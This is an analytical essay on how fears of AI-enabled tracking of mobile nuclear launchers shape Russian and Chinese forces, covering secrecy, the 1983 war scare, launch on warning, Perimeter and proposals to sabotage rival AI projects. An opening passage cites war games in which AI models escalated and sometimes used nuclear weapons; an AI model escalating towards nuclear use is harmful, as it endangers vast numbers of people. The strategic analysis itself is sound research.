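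Her argument matters in practice if governments build these assumptions into software. For example, Russia might send mobile launchers out of garrison to warn NATO to stay out of a war. An American program that classifies dispersal as preparation for an attack could then report that a Russian launch is becoming more likely. If American forces went on alert in response, a Russian program could classify the alert as preparation for a disarming strike, even though both programs were working as designed. Zatsepina also cites war games in which AI models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons, though she calls such experiments limited and stylised.

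The 2024 doctrine only partly supports Zatsepina's argument. Its aims include stopping escalation and ending hostilities on terms acceptable to Russia, which fits her wider meaning of deterrence. But it also says the purpose of nuclear deterrence is to make an adversary realise that retaliation is inevitable, and it requires forces able to inflict "assured unacceptable damage". A Western strategist would recognise both ideas. Zatsepina writes that the document treats precise conventional weapons and information confrontation as core parts of Russian deterrence, but the official English text mentions precise conventional weapons only among the threats from adversaries, and "information" measures only once, in a list. The 2014 Military Doctrine, which she also cites, is better evidence for this claim.

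Like Russia, the United States is deliberately ambiguous about when it would use nuclear weapons. It has never promised not to use them first, and it does not say exactly what would cause it to do so.

Russia's reaction to Ukraine's attacks doesn't settle the matter. A doctrine of early escalation might have led to a stronger response, but Russia could have chosen not to escalate against a weaker enemy under either logic. Zatsepina calls her analysis conceptual and makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

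Her mechanism also applies only to software that needs a theory of deterrence, such as a program that estimates why launchers moved, and not to one that just finds them in satellite images. Human analysts already misread Russia by assuming that it thinks as they do, a habit she discusses. AI would add to the danger mainly by producing the same mistake faster, or by making it look more objective than an officer's opinion.

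### How the Russian case differs from China's

Russia has less reason than China to fear that AI could disarm it soon. Its force is larger and on higher alert, and in the earlier calculations it could still retaliate against an attacker that would probably disarm China.

Russia has more reason than China to fear falling behind in AI, because its AI industry is much weaker. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian military AI depends on smuggled Western chips. It also reports that the Kremlin's arms programme for 2027 to 2036, finalised in December 2025, includes plans to integrate AI into the strategic nuclear forces. These plans show that Moscow values AI, but not necessarily because it fears for its missiles, since the same programme extends AI to air defence, communications and electronic warfare.

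There is also less evidence about Russian views on AI than about Chinese ones. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) tabulated published interest in nuclear uses of AI by country and found official and expert sources for China but only expert sources for Russia. Her table covers what countries might want from AI rather than what they fear from a rival's. On those fears, she reports that Chinese analysts explicitly connect AI with threats to a second strike, and that Beijing says nuclear-armed states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's nuclear forces. Nobody has published a review of Russian writings comparable to Buckley's survey of more than 100 Chinese studies.

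Some of this difference may reflect secrecy, or the difficulty Western researchers have had working with Russian colleagues since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian strategists may also think AI changes little about a threat they have planned against for decades. Readers can be fairly confident that Moscow fears a disarming strike, or at least plans and spends as though it does, but much less confident that AI is a major reason.

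## Why the fears persist when the capability is unproven

No public evidence shows that American AI can find most Russian or Chinese launchers, and some specialists in both countries doubt that it could. The fear persists because no government can easily check what another's software can do, and a government that guesses wrong could lose its deterrent.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) is an early account of this problem, based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. In Santa Monica, 16 people imagined future confrontations, including one after the collapse of New START, and discussed which uses of AI would attract nuclear-armed states. In San Francisco, 19 people debated whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. In Arlington, 15 people, some from the US Army and the State Department, considered how to defeat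 such tracking and preferred attacking the sensors and communications to attacking the AI itself.

The San Francisco participants disagreed sharply. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track the launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought defenders could prevent this by fooling the software. Geist and Lohn called people who thought the task would be too hard for AI even by 2040 "Complacents", those who expected AI to endanger existing forces "Alarmists", and those who thought an enemy could trick the AI "Subversionists". The possibility of tricking AI might reassure a country that trusted its own ability to do so, but it might also tempt a country to strike first if it believed it could hide the attack from the other side's software.

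Geist and Lohn argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. They thought a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works, and gave the example of an attack on mobile missile launchers. In RAND's model, an attacker using missiles with a ten-minute flight would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover a single launcher, but only one or two cruise missiles if it fired them from nearby. A country that saw such cruise missiles arrive near its borders might fire its own missiles before losing them, even if the attacker's tracking was too poor to disarm it.

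This argument is plausible, but the workshops recorded what experts thought rivals would fear, which is weak evidence of what Moscow and Beijing actually fear.

### Nobody can count software

Anyone with satellite photographs can count silos, and inspectors under New START could count the warheads on a missile. But better recognition software could greatly reduce the false alarms from existing satellites without any change in orbit that China could see.

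An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, compares detecting a rival's advances in AI with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw further evidence. There is no comparable way to detect advances in AI, and the article notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress surprised outsiders even though its models are openly available.

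Equipment that analysts can see may mislead them too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's description of advanced weapons as "black boxes" in peacetime. Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns in plain view, while the American ships, which were better, kept their missiles inside the hull. A Chinese analyst who judged American AI by the number of data centres could similarly overestimate or underestimate it.

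### The same tool can find different launchers

The United States has an obvious reason to look for North Korea's mobile launchers, and Geist and Lohn note that Russia and China fear the same technology could mature into a threat to them. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would also want to find and destroy the conventional missiles aimed at their bases. Software that could recognise a conventional DF-26 launcher would probably recognise a nuclear one. An American official could truthfully say that the Pentagon had bought the software for a conventional war, but a later president could still use it to target nuclear launchers.

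In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance reports into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Computers were far less capable then, but a Russian planner who knows of the project has reason to doubt that Washington has lost interest in the idea.

### Why silence does not reassure

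Some military capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the United States hid its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s so that Moscow would not make them quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to regain part of the ability they had lost. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Washington had good reason to say nothing about it, because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

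Governments sometimes gain more by revealing a secret capability than by hiding it. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted the pilots' conversations, which exposed Moscow's false account. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly. Green and Long (2020) generalise from such cases in *Conceal or Reveal?*, arguing that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could replace and that the adversary would struggle to counter.

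By this reasoning, the United States would probably hide software that could find Chinese launchers, because China could respond quickly with netting and decoys. But the United States might instead hint at such software to deter China.

A simple calculation shows how little a rival can learn from silence. Suppose a Chinese planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States has a secret way to track launchers, and that such a capability would stay hidden nine times in ten. The planner looks for signs of it and finds none. The revised estimate is

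(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.99

or about 9 per cent. If the capability would stay hidden only half the time, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would stay hidden one time in ten, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent. The planner's trust in American secrecy therefore keeps the fear alive.

Bad news changes the estimate much more. Suppose the planner then reads a leaked claim that American software can follow launchers, and thinks such a leak is twice as likely if the capability exists. The estimate rises from 9 to about 17 per cent. An American denial would not change it if Washington would deny the capability whether or not it existed.

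The planner has to supply the starting estimate for this calculation, and someone who began at 1 per cent would stay close to 1 per cent after the silence. The calculation also treats the silence as a single observation. If the capability had a fresh one-in-ten chance of coming to light every year, ten quiet years would reduce a 10 per cent estimate to about 4 per cent. But software changes constantly, so the planner can learn little about a program that American engineers finished last month from ten years without a leak about older ones.

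Even an apparent revelation may be false. Green and Long write that in the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed it misleading details about how. In 1984 an American missile in the Homing Overlay Experiment hit a dummy warhead in space. American auditors later found that the Pentagon had planned to fake a hit in earlier tests, though they concluded that the 1984 hit was genuine. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the experiment as a case study in revealing weapons for strategic advantage. An article in War on the Rocks recommends disclosures that make rivals doubt their own forces and waste money. A Chinese reader of that advice would have reason to distrust American demonstrations as well as American silence.

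### Planning for the worst

Military planners also have good reasons to prepare for threats they consider unlikely. If better camouflage costs one unit and would prevent a loss worth 50, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. The planner who still puts the chance of American tracking at 9 per cent should therefore buy it, if tracking would lead to the loss. Officers also have an incentive to warn of threats that may not be real, because a warning may bring them a larger budget and ignoring a real threat could lose a war.

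Long service lives make military planners more cautious. A submarine designed today may serve for 40 years, so its designers have to consider sensors that nobody has built yet. Geist and Lohn observed that Russian military analysts tended to treat both current and future American capabilities as dire threats.

### What Washington says in public

American public statements give foreign planners ample reason to worry, although each has a less threatening explanation. In 2013 the Pentagon told Congress that US nuclear guidance required "significant counterforce capabilities" against potential adversaries. American officials explain that aiming at military forces is more lawful than aiming at cities. Supporters of damage limitation add that allies would trust American protection more if the United States could limit the harm to itself. Neither explanation reassures Chinese commanders, because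 their launchers are still targets.

The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official US statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were American targets. One of the US Navy's reasons for targeting them was to keep the Soviet fleet at home protecting them, away from Atlantic convoys.

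In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate that AI would improve "situational awareness" and speed up human decisions. On a benign reading, this would give a president facing an attack more time to think. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to nuclear use. But Saalman notes that the Trump administration published no review of its own in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy has changed.

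Saalman surveyed published reports of AI-driven sensor pods for the B-52 bomber and of American national laboratories using OpenAI's models. The laboratories' work includes managing and securing the nuclear stockpile. American openness lets foreign analysts check some claims, but it also means they learn of more programmes to fear.

American AI policy has become more assertive in tone. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", though most of it concerns data centres, regulation and exports, and its supporters see it as a response to Chinese competition. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and includes projects on drone swarms and on AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks. The strategy's stated purpose is to win conventional wars faster than an enemy that is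 also adopting AI, but Beijing cannot assume that these tools would not be used in a nuclear campaign.

Some people in the AI industry have gone further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in superintelligence could be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, partly because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers. That same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

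Aschenbrenner urged Washington to protect American laboratories from spies, Amodei feared that authoritarian governments would take the lead, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warned against a race. AI companies also attract investors and government customers by describing their technology as powerful. Foreign planners can allow for exaggeration, but they don't know how much there is. The Modern War Institute article advises American officials to tone down talk of AI wonder weapons, because such talk could worsen a two-rival nuclear competition that the United States may not be able to afford.

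### The war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union feared a surprise attack in the early 1980s, and its search for signs of one is the best-documented example of a nuclear power looking for a threat it could not observe. According to a CIA history (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations, in an effort called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

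The fear had some basis. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, estimated that 95 per cent of the Soviet silo-based missiles could launch within minutes, but found the rest of the force much less ready. No bombers were on runway alert, and only about 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were on patrol or in transit. The board added that Moscow knew a good deal about American success in tracking submarines.

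Soviet planners also overestimated the Pershing II, an American missile that reached West Germany in late 1983. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to hit Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500 kilometres and believed it could destroy command posts around the capital. The Soviets calculated that the missile cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes, from a little over 15 for a submarine-launched missile.

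The KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to measure the danger with a computer model, usually called VRYAN. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements, including military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the war with Nazi Germany. The model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its designers considered 70 percent comfortable and thought the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior at 40 percent. The score reportedly fell to 45 percent in 1984.

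According to the board, the KGB wanted the model to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. The model's designers assumed that the United States would attack when it thought it had the advantage, as Germany had in 1941. But the score measured only relative Soviet strength, so it couldn't show whether an American president wanted war.

KGB headquarters told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said they were told to count lit windows at government offices and watch for blood drives. By his account, officers did not believe the alarming reports they wrote but sent them because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters then treated the reports as evidence. The board found that the KGB had also set up a large unit for this work in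 the United States.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons after an imaginary Soviet invasion. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces.

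Historians disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, published in the Australian journal The Strategist, describes a world on the brink of nuclear war. The board was more cautious, believing that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack, perhaps under cover of an exercise, but finding it difficult to judge how worried Soviet commanders were about Able Archer itself.

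The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the idea that the 1983 Able Archer exercise nearly led to war. He argues that the alarming account depends largely on Gordievsky, who recalled seeing urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November but produced no document linking RYAN to the exercise. Miles used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and concluded that RYAN was still a young research project in 1983, far from operational. Soviet memoirs describe the shooting down of the Korean airliner as a dangerous moment but don't mention Able Archer. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

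Miles makes a strong case that Moscow did not come close to attacking during the exercise. He is less able to rule out that Soviet leaders were seriously afraid, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and the KGB did not always trust its allies with information. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, includes 233 pages of translated East German files that confirm a joint effort from 1981 to 1989 to detect a Western first strike. A government would hardly sustain such an effort for eight years purely for show, but it might do so as a precaution against an attack it considered unlikely.

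### Mistaking fear for propaganda

American intelligence analysts made the opposite mistake in 1984. In May and August they told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. They had some reason for suspicion, because Moscow was trying to turn Western Europeans against the new American missiles. But the Soviet Union had also recalled reservists, shortened the time its missile submarines needed to get ready, and stopped lending soldiers for the harvest. These steps took far more effort than a speech and would have been a wasteful way to influence foreign opinion, especially since Moscow kept some of them secret.

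The board criticised the analysts for giving one confident answer. It recommended setting out each plausible explanation, how likely it was, and how much harm the United States would suffer by wrongly rejecting it. Under this approach, a rival's complaints can deserve attention even if they are probably propaganda. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that the complaints are propaganda, and that ignoring a real fear would do ten times as much harm as taking a false one seriously. If taking a false fear seriously does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10, or 2, from ignoring the complaints and 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, from taking them seriously.

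That result depends on how much a government must give up to respond. The United States gave up almost nothing when Perroots showed restraint in 1983, while cancelling the Pershing deployment would have been a major concession to Moscow. A government that made large concessions whenever a rival claimed to be afraid would invite more such claims. A government can still avoid needless provocation while it looks for better evidence.

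In 1984, Washington's own secrecy made it hard for officials to find that evidence. Many told the board that they could not match secret American military activity with the Soviet behaviour it might have caused. The FBI reported that American agencies had sometimes given double agents material that Moscow could have read as a sign that the United States was planning a pre-emptive attack. The analysts who described the Soviet fear as propaganda may not have known that their own government had contributed to it.

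## How Russia and China adapt their forces

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent can act long before anyone proves the threat is real, and every way of protecting the deterrent carries its own danger.

| Response | What it buys | What it costs | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and silos | The attacker has more to destroy | Money, plutonium and years of work | The rival builds more too |
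| Better hiding | Weapons survive a more capable search | Looser control over crews | Dispersal looks like preparation to attack |
| Weapons that evade defences | More of the surviving weapons get through | Long, failure-prone development | Accidents, and less warning for the rival |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before they can be hit | Sensors and constant alert | A false alarm starts a war |
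| Delegated or automated launch | Retaliation follows even if the leaders die | Leaders give up control | An unauthorised or mistaken launch |
| Sabotage of the rival's AI | Time to adapt | Spies and hackers, who may fail | The rival retaliates |

### China's silos and early warning

China's 320 desert silos force an attacker to use more warheads, but they add little to Chinese retaliation if the missiles stay inside until the attack arrives. In the earlier calculation, launching 20 silo missiles in time added more to China's retaliation than filling all 343 silos and waiting. China therefore has a strong reason to detect an attack and launch before the warheads land.

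The Pentagon believes China is preparing to do this, and calls the posture "early warning counterstrike". Kristensen and Korda quote its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025. According to the report, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack. China has at least three of the infrared satellites.

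In the earlier example of a 30-minute flight, leaders who waited for radar confirmation had about ten minutes to decide. Chinese leaders who acted on a satellite alert in the fourth minute would have about 21 minutes, but they would be less certain that the attack was real. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in 14 minutes would leave them about five minutes, even if they relied on the satellites alone.

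China has also practised the launches. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as a sign that it could launch from many silos rapidly. An analyst's blog post, *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (horsdoeuvresofbattle.blog, 2024), points to large underground facilities at the silo fields, which the analyst believes will store warheads. Storing warheads nearby would shorten the time China needs to arm the missiles.

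The drills show that crews can fire quickly, but not that leaders would order them to fire before the first incoming warhead exploded. With most of its warheads still in storage, China could probably launch very few nuclear weapons on warning today. Launching on warning would be consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first if the warning was correct, but launching after a false alarm would break that promise by mistake.

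### The submarine test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at Middlebury College, thought it was probably the JL-3, China's newest submarine missile, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews. He expected more tests because China has tested its long-range missiles less than other countries. China had already launched a missile from a nuclear-powered submarine in 1988, although the South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) called the July test the first known launch of this kind.

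The missile's range affects where the submarine can hide. Seattle is about 11,000 kilometres from the Chinese submarine base on Hainan island, and about 8,600 from the Bohai Gulf. In *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the Chinese military commentator Zhang Junshe put the range at more than 8,000 kilometres. If the range is only slightly longer than that, a submarine in the South China Sea would have to leave its protected waters before it could hit the continental United States.

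Zhang also claimed that the test showed China could reliably retaliate from anywhere in the western Pacific. A single launch that China planned in advance shows that the missile flies and the crew can fire it, but it isn't evidence that the submarine could stay hidden from the US Navy or receive an order during a war.

### What else explains the Chinese build-up

AI came too late to have started China's build-up, but a more general fear that its nuclear forces would not survive an attack could have. Chinese planners were already worried about American missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and better satellites before work on the silos began in 2020. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important motive for modernisation in every nuclear-armed state may be keeping a secure second strike as rivals improve their weapons and defences. They also list ageing equipment, corporate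 lobbying and the lack of arms control treaties as reasons.

Another possible explanation is that Beijing wants enough nuclear weapons to make Washington hesitate before joining a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon report says that by 2027 the PLA must be able to achieve "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan and "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic areas. It adds that the war in Ukraine has reinforced the importance the PLA attaches to its nuclear expansion. But Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, so the war also came too late to explain the silos.

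The build-up may also be partly about status, since Xi wants a "world-class" military by 2049. It is hard to infer these motives from the weapons. A force that could hold the United States back in a war over Taiwan would have to survive an American attack, so it would need the same silos, submarines and early-warning satellites as a purely defensive one.

China's warhead numbers show little sign of sudden alarm about AI. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon found that production had slowed by 2024. SIPRI's estimate of the stockpile rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025, but China would have to add about 76 a year to reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon forecasts by the end of 2030. The slowdown might be due to a plutonium shortage or corruption investigations in the Chinese military rather than to confidence. If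 fear of AI is affecting Chinese decisions, it is more likely to show in early warning, alert levels and concealment than in the number of warheads.

### Weapons that go around the defences

Russia has put much of its effort into weapons that missile interceptors could not easily stop. One is Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that should be able to fly for many hours and approach from any direction. In October 2025 Russia claimed one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The test followed several catastrophic failures, and Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably still years from service.

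The claimed flight averaged about 930 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. Burevestnik would therefore arrive many hours after Russia's ballistic missiles, and fighter aircraft could shoot it down if they found it. Testing it is also dangerous. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. American officials concluded that the victims had been recovering a Burevestnik from the sea.

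Russia also claimed to have tested Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, in October 2025. The next month it launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidons. The submarine may enter service in late 2026. In theory a Poseidon could wait near the American coast for years, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is disputed whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment. Even at 100 km/h, a Poseidon would take 60 hours to travel 6,000 kilometres.

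Slow weapons can still deter an attack, because retaliation doesn't have to be quick. But Russia's ballistic missiles already carry far more warheads than the United States could intercept, so neither weapon adds much today. They would matter more if the United States built thousands of interceptors in orbit, though even then Russia could put more warheads and decoys on its existing missiles. Sarmat, Russia's main new missile for heavy loads, is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed, including one in 2025 that badly damaged the launch site.

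In 2021 China tested a different way around the defences, sending a glider into low orbit on a rocket before bringing it down towards a target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars are set up to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. It might help Chinese retaliatory missiles get past interceptors, but it would also give Washington less warning of a surprise attack.

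### The price of launching on warning

Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and its officers and leaders fail to catch one in a thousand. The chance of a mistaken launch over ten years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰

or about 1 per cent. If they fail to catch one in a hundred, it is nearly 10 per cent. The United States and Russia have long been able to launch on warning. If China joined them and each of the three had the same record, the chance that at least one would launch by mistake over ten years would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 26 per cent at the higher.

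Four past alarms show what catching a mistake involves:

- In November 1979 the training scenario in the American warning computer led fighters to take off before officers had ruled out an attack.
- In June 1980 a faulty computer chip put changing numbers of Soviet missiles on American screens. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors.
- In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five and reported a malfunction.
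- In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the computer's warning against separate sensors, while Petrov relied largely on his own sense of how a war would begin. The satellites he monitored had been in full service for only about a year, and China's warning system is similarly new. Historians disagree about how close the 1995 alarm came to causing a launch.

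The record is not enough to show whether the failure rate is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. Even if officers had caught 100 serious alarms in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

Better software could reduce false alarms and still increase the risk. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, worries, like some Chinese authors, that officers will trust a machine over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. He cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid missed, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. If new software halved the number of false alarms, but officers who trusted it failed to catch one in a hundred instead of one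 in a thousand, the risk over ten years would rise from about 1 to 5 per cent.

Whether a government accepts this risk depends on how much it fears an attack. If it thinks an American first strike has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, and that launch on warning would prevent it, even the lower accident risk is ten times as large. If it puts the chance of a strike at 5 per cent, launch on warning looks much safer than waiting. An exaggerated fear of American AI could therefore persuade Beijing to accept a real risk of accidental war.

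### Perimeter

A government can arrange for retaliation even if its leaders are dead, instead of firing early. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the system would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

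Experts dispute how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most descriptions an officer still makes the final decision, so the popular name "Dead Hand" exaggerates how automated it is. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was on combat duty, but outsiders do not know whether it operates all the time or only after leaders switch it on in a crisis.

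Perimeter could make Russia less likely to act on a false alarm. Leaders who trust it can wait for proof of an attack, because killing them would not prevent retaliation. But the system could also be triggered in peacetime by a broken communications link and an accidental explosion. Giving more people the power to launch adds another risk. If 100 officers could each order a launch, and each had a one in 100,000 chance a year of doing so without good reason, the chance of such a launch over ten years would be about 1 per cent.

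### Which states take risks with AI

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces, because it has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. A government that expects an attack to destroy its weapons or kill its leaders may decide that automation is worth the risk of an accident. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States, whose officials have shown little enthusiasm for automation. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on the new B-21 because of its nuclear mission.

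He expects the danger to be greatest while people overestimate a new technology. Accidents and disappointment may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience teaches them how well it performs. Autocrats might also take more risks because they distrust their own soldiers, and an algorithm would leave fewer people who could disobey an order.

Horowitz also acknowledges reasons for caution. Armed forces want their equipment to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. He calls his argument theoretical because there is hardly any evidence yet of how states use AI in their nuclear systems.

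Russia does not fit Horowitz's theory that countries are more likely to automate their nuclear forces when they doubt their second strike. It has one of the two most secure second strikes in the world, yet it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. China has more reason to doubt its second strike, so in that respect it fits the theory better. But it has not yet openly endorsed automation, and it has publicly committed to human control over nuclear use.

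### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate its launch decisions, or claim to have done so, to frighten an opponent into backing down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report an experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Moscow threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some were randomly assigned to read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO forces intervening, and others that humans would control the launch.

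Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would carry out the automated threat. The politicians were 9 points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the automated threat may have made the politicians less certain about what Russia would do.

The result is much stronger for the public than for politicians. If about 50 politicians read each version, a gap of 9 points or more would appear by chance roughly a third of the time even if automation made no difference. The participants also had to accept that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed without revealing the code, and the enemy would know that the government had a reason to bluff.

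A state that fears a first strike could use the same automated nuclear launch system to retaliate or to coerce other countries. Russia, for example, might build one so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed, and later use it to threaten Estonia. NATO could not tell from the system alone which purpose Russia had in mind.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Besides protecting its weapons from AI, a country could act against the AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of Scale AI) call this approach "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built a superintelligence that might let it dominate everyone else. The threatened country could spy on the project, secretly disrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data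 centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every government expected this, none would risk seeking a monopoly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this standoff already nearly exists. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and be more open about their projects.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A government can wait for a nuclear attack and then retaliate, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded. Outsiders cannot see when software becomes a threat to a nuclear force, so a frightened government would be tempted to act early, perhaps against a project that would never have threatened it.

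Sabotage may also delay US developers only briefly. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the latest one, and they can spread the work across several sites. Destroying data centres would cause a longer delay, but it would leave existing models running elsewhere. Even a one-year delay could help China, though, by giving it time to hide its launchers better.

The standoff would be uneven, because the United States and China each have AI projects that the other could damage, while Russia has little for Washington to sabotage in return. Moscow would therefore have less to lose from starting a sabotage campaign, unless Washington responded against something else. An attack on an American data centre might also interrupt services that the US military uses, so Washington could mistake an attempt to slow down AI for the start of a war.

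## How a crisis could turn the fear into nuclear use

Sending out launchers, mounting warheads and preparing to launch on warning protect a country against a first strike, but in a crisis they can also look like preparations to strike first. Two governments that want to avoid a nuclear war could therefore start one because each fears the other is about to attack.

### The householder and the burglar

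The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this danger in a paper for RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

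Schelling then asked whether rational people would fall into this trap, and his answer was less alarming than the story. In the version published in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), each side has a known chance of attacking without good reason, perhaps by mistake. In one example he valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war in which both sides attack at 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack at −0.5. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, both hold back, and worrying about the other's worries changes nothing. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, both attack at once, because the calmer side has to protect itself and its rival knows this. Both sides can see whether the original danger justifies an attack, so fear does not build up gradually in this model.

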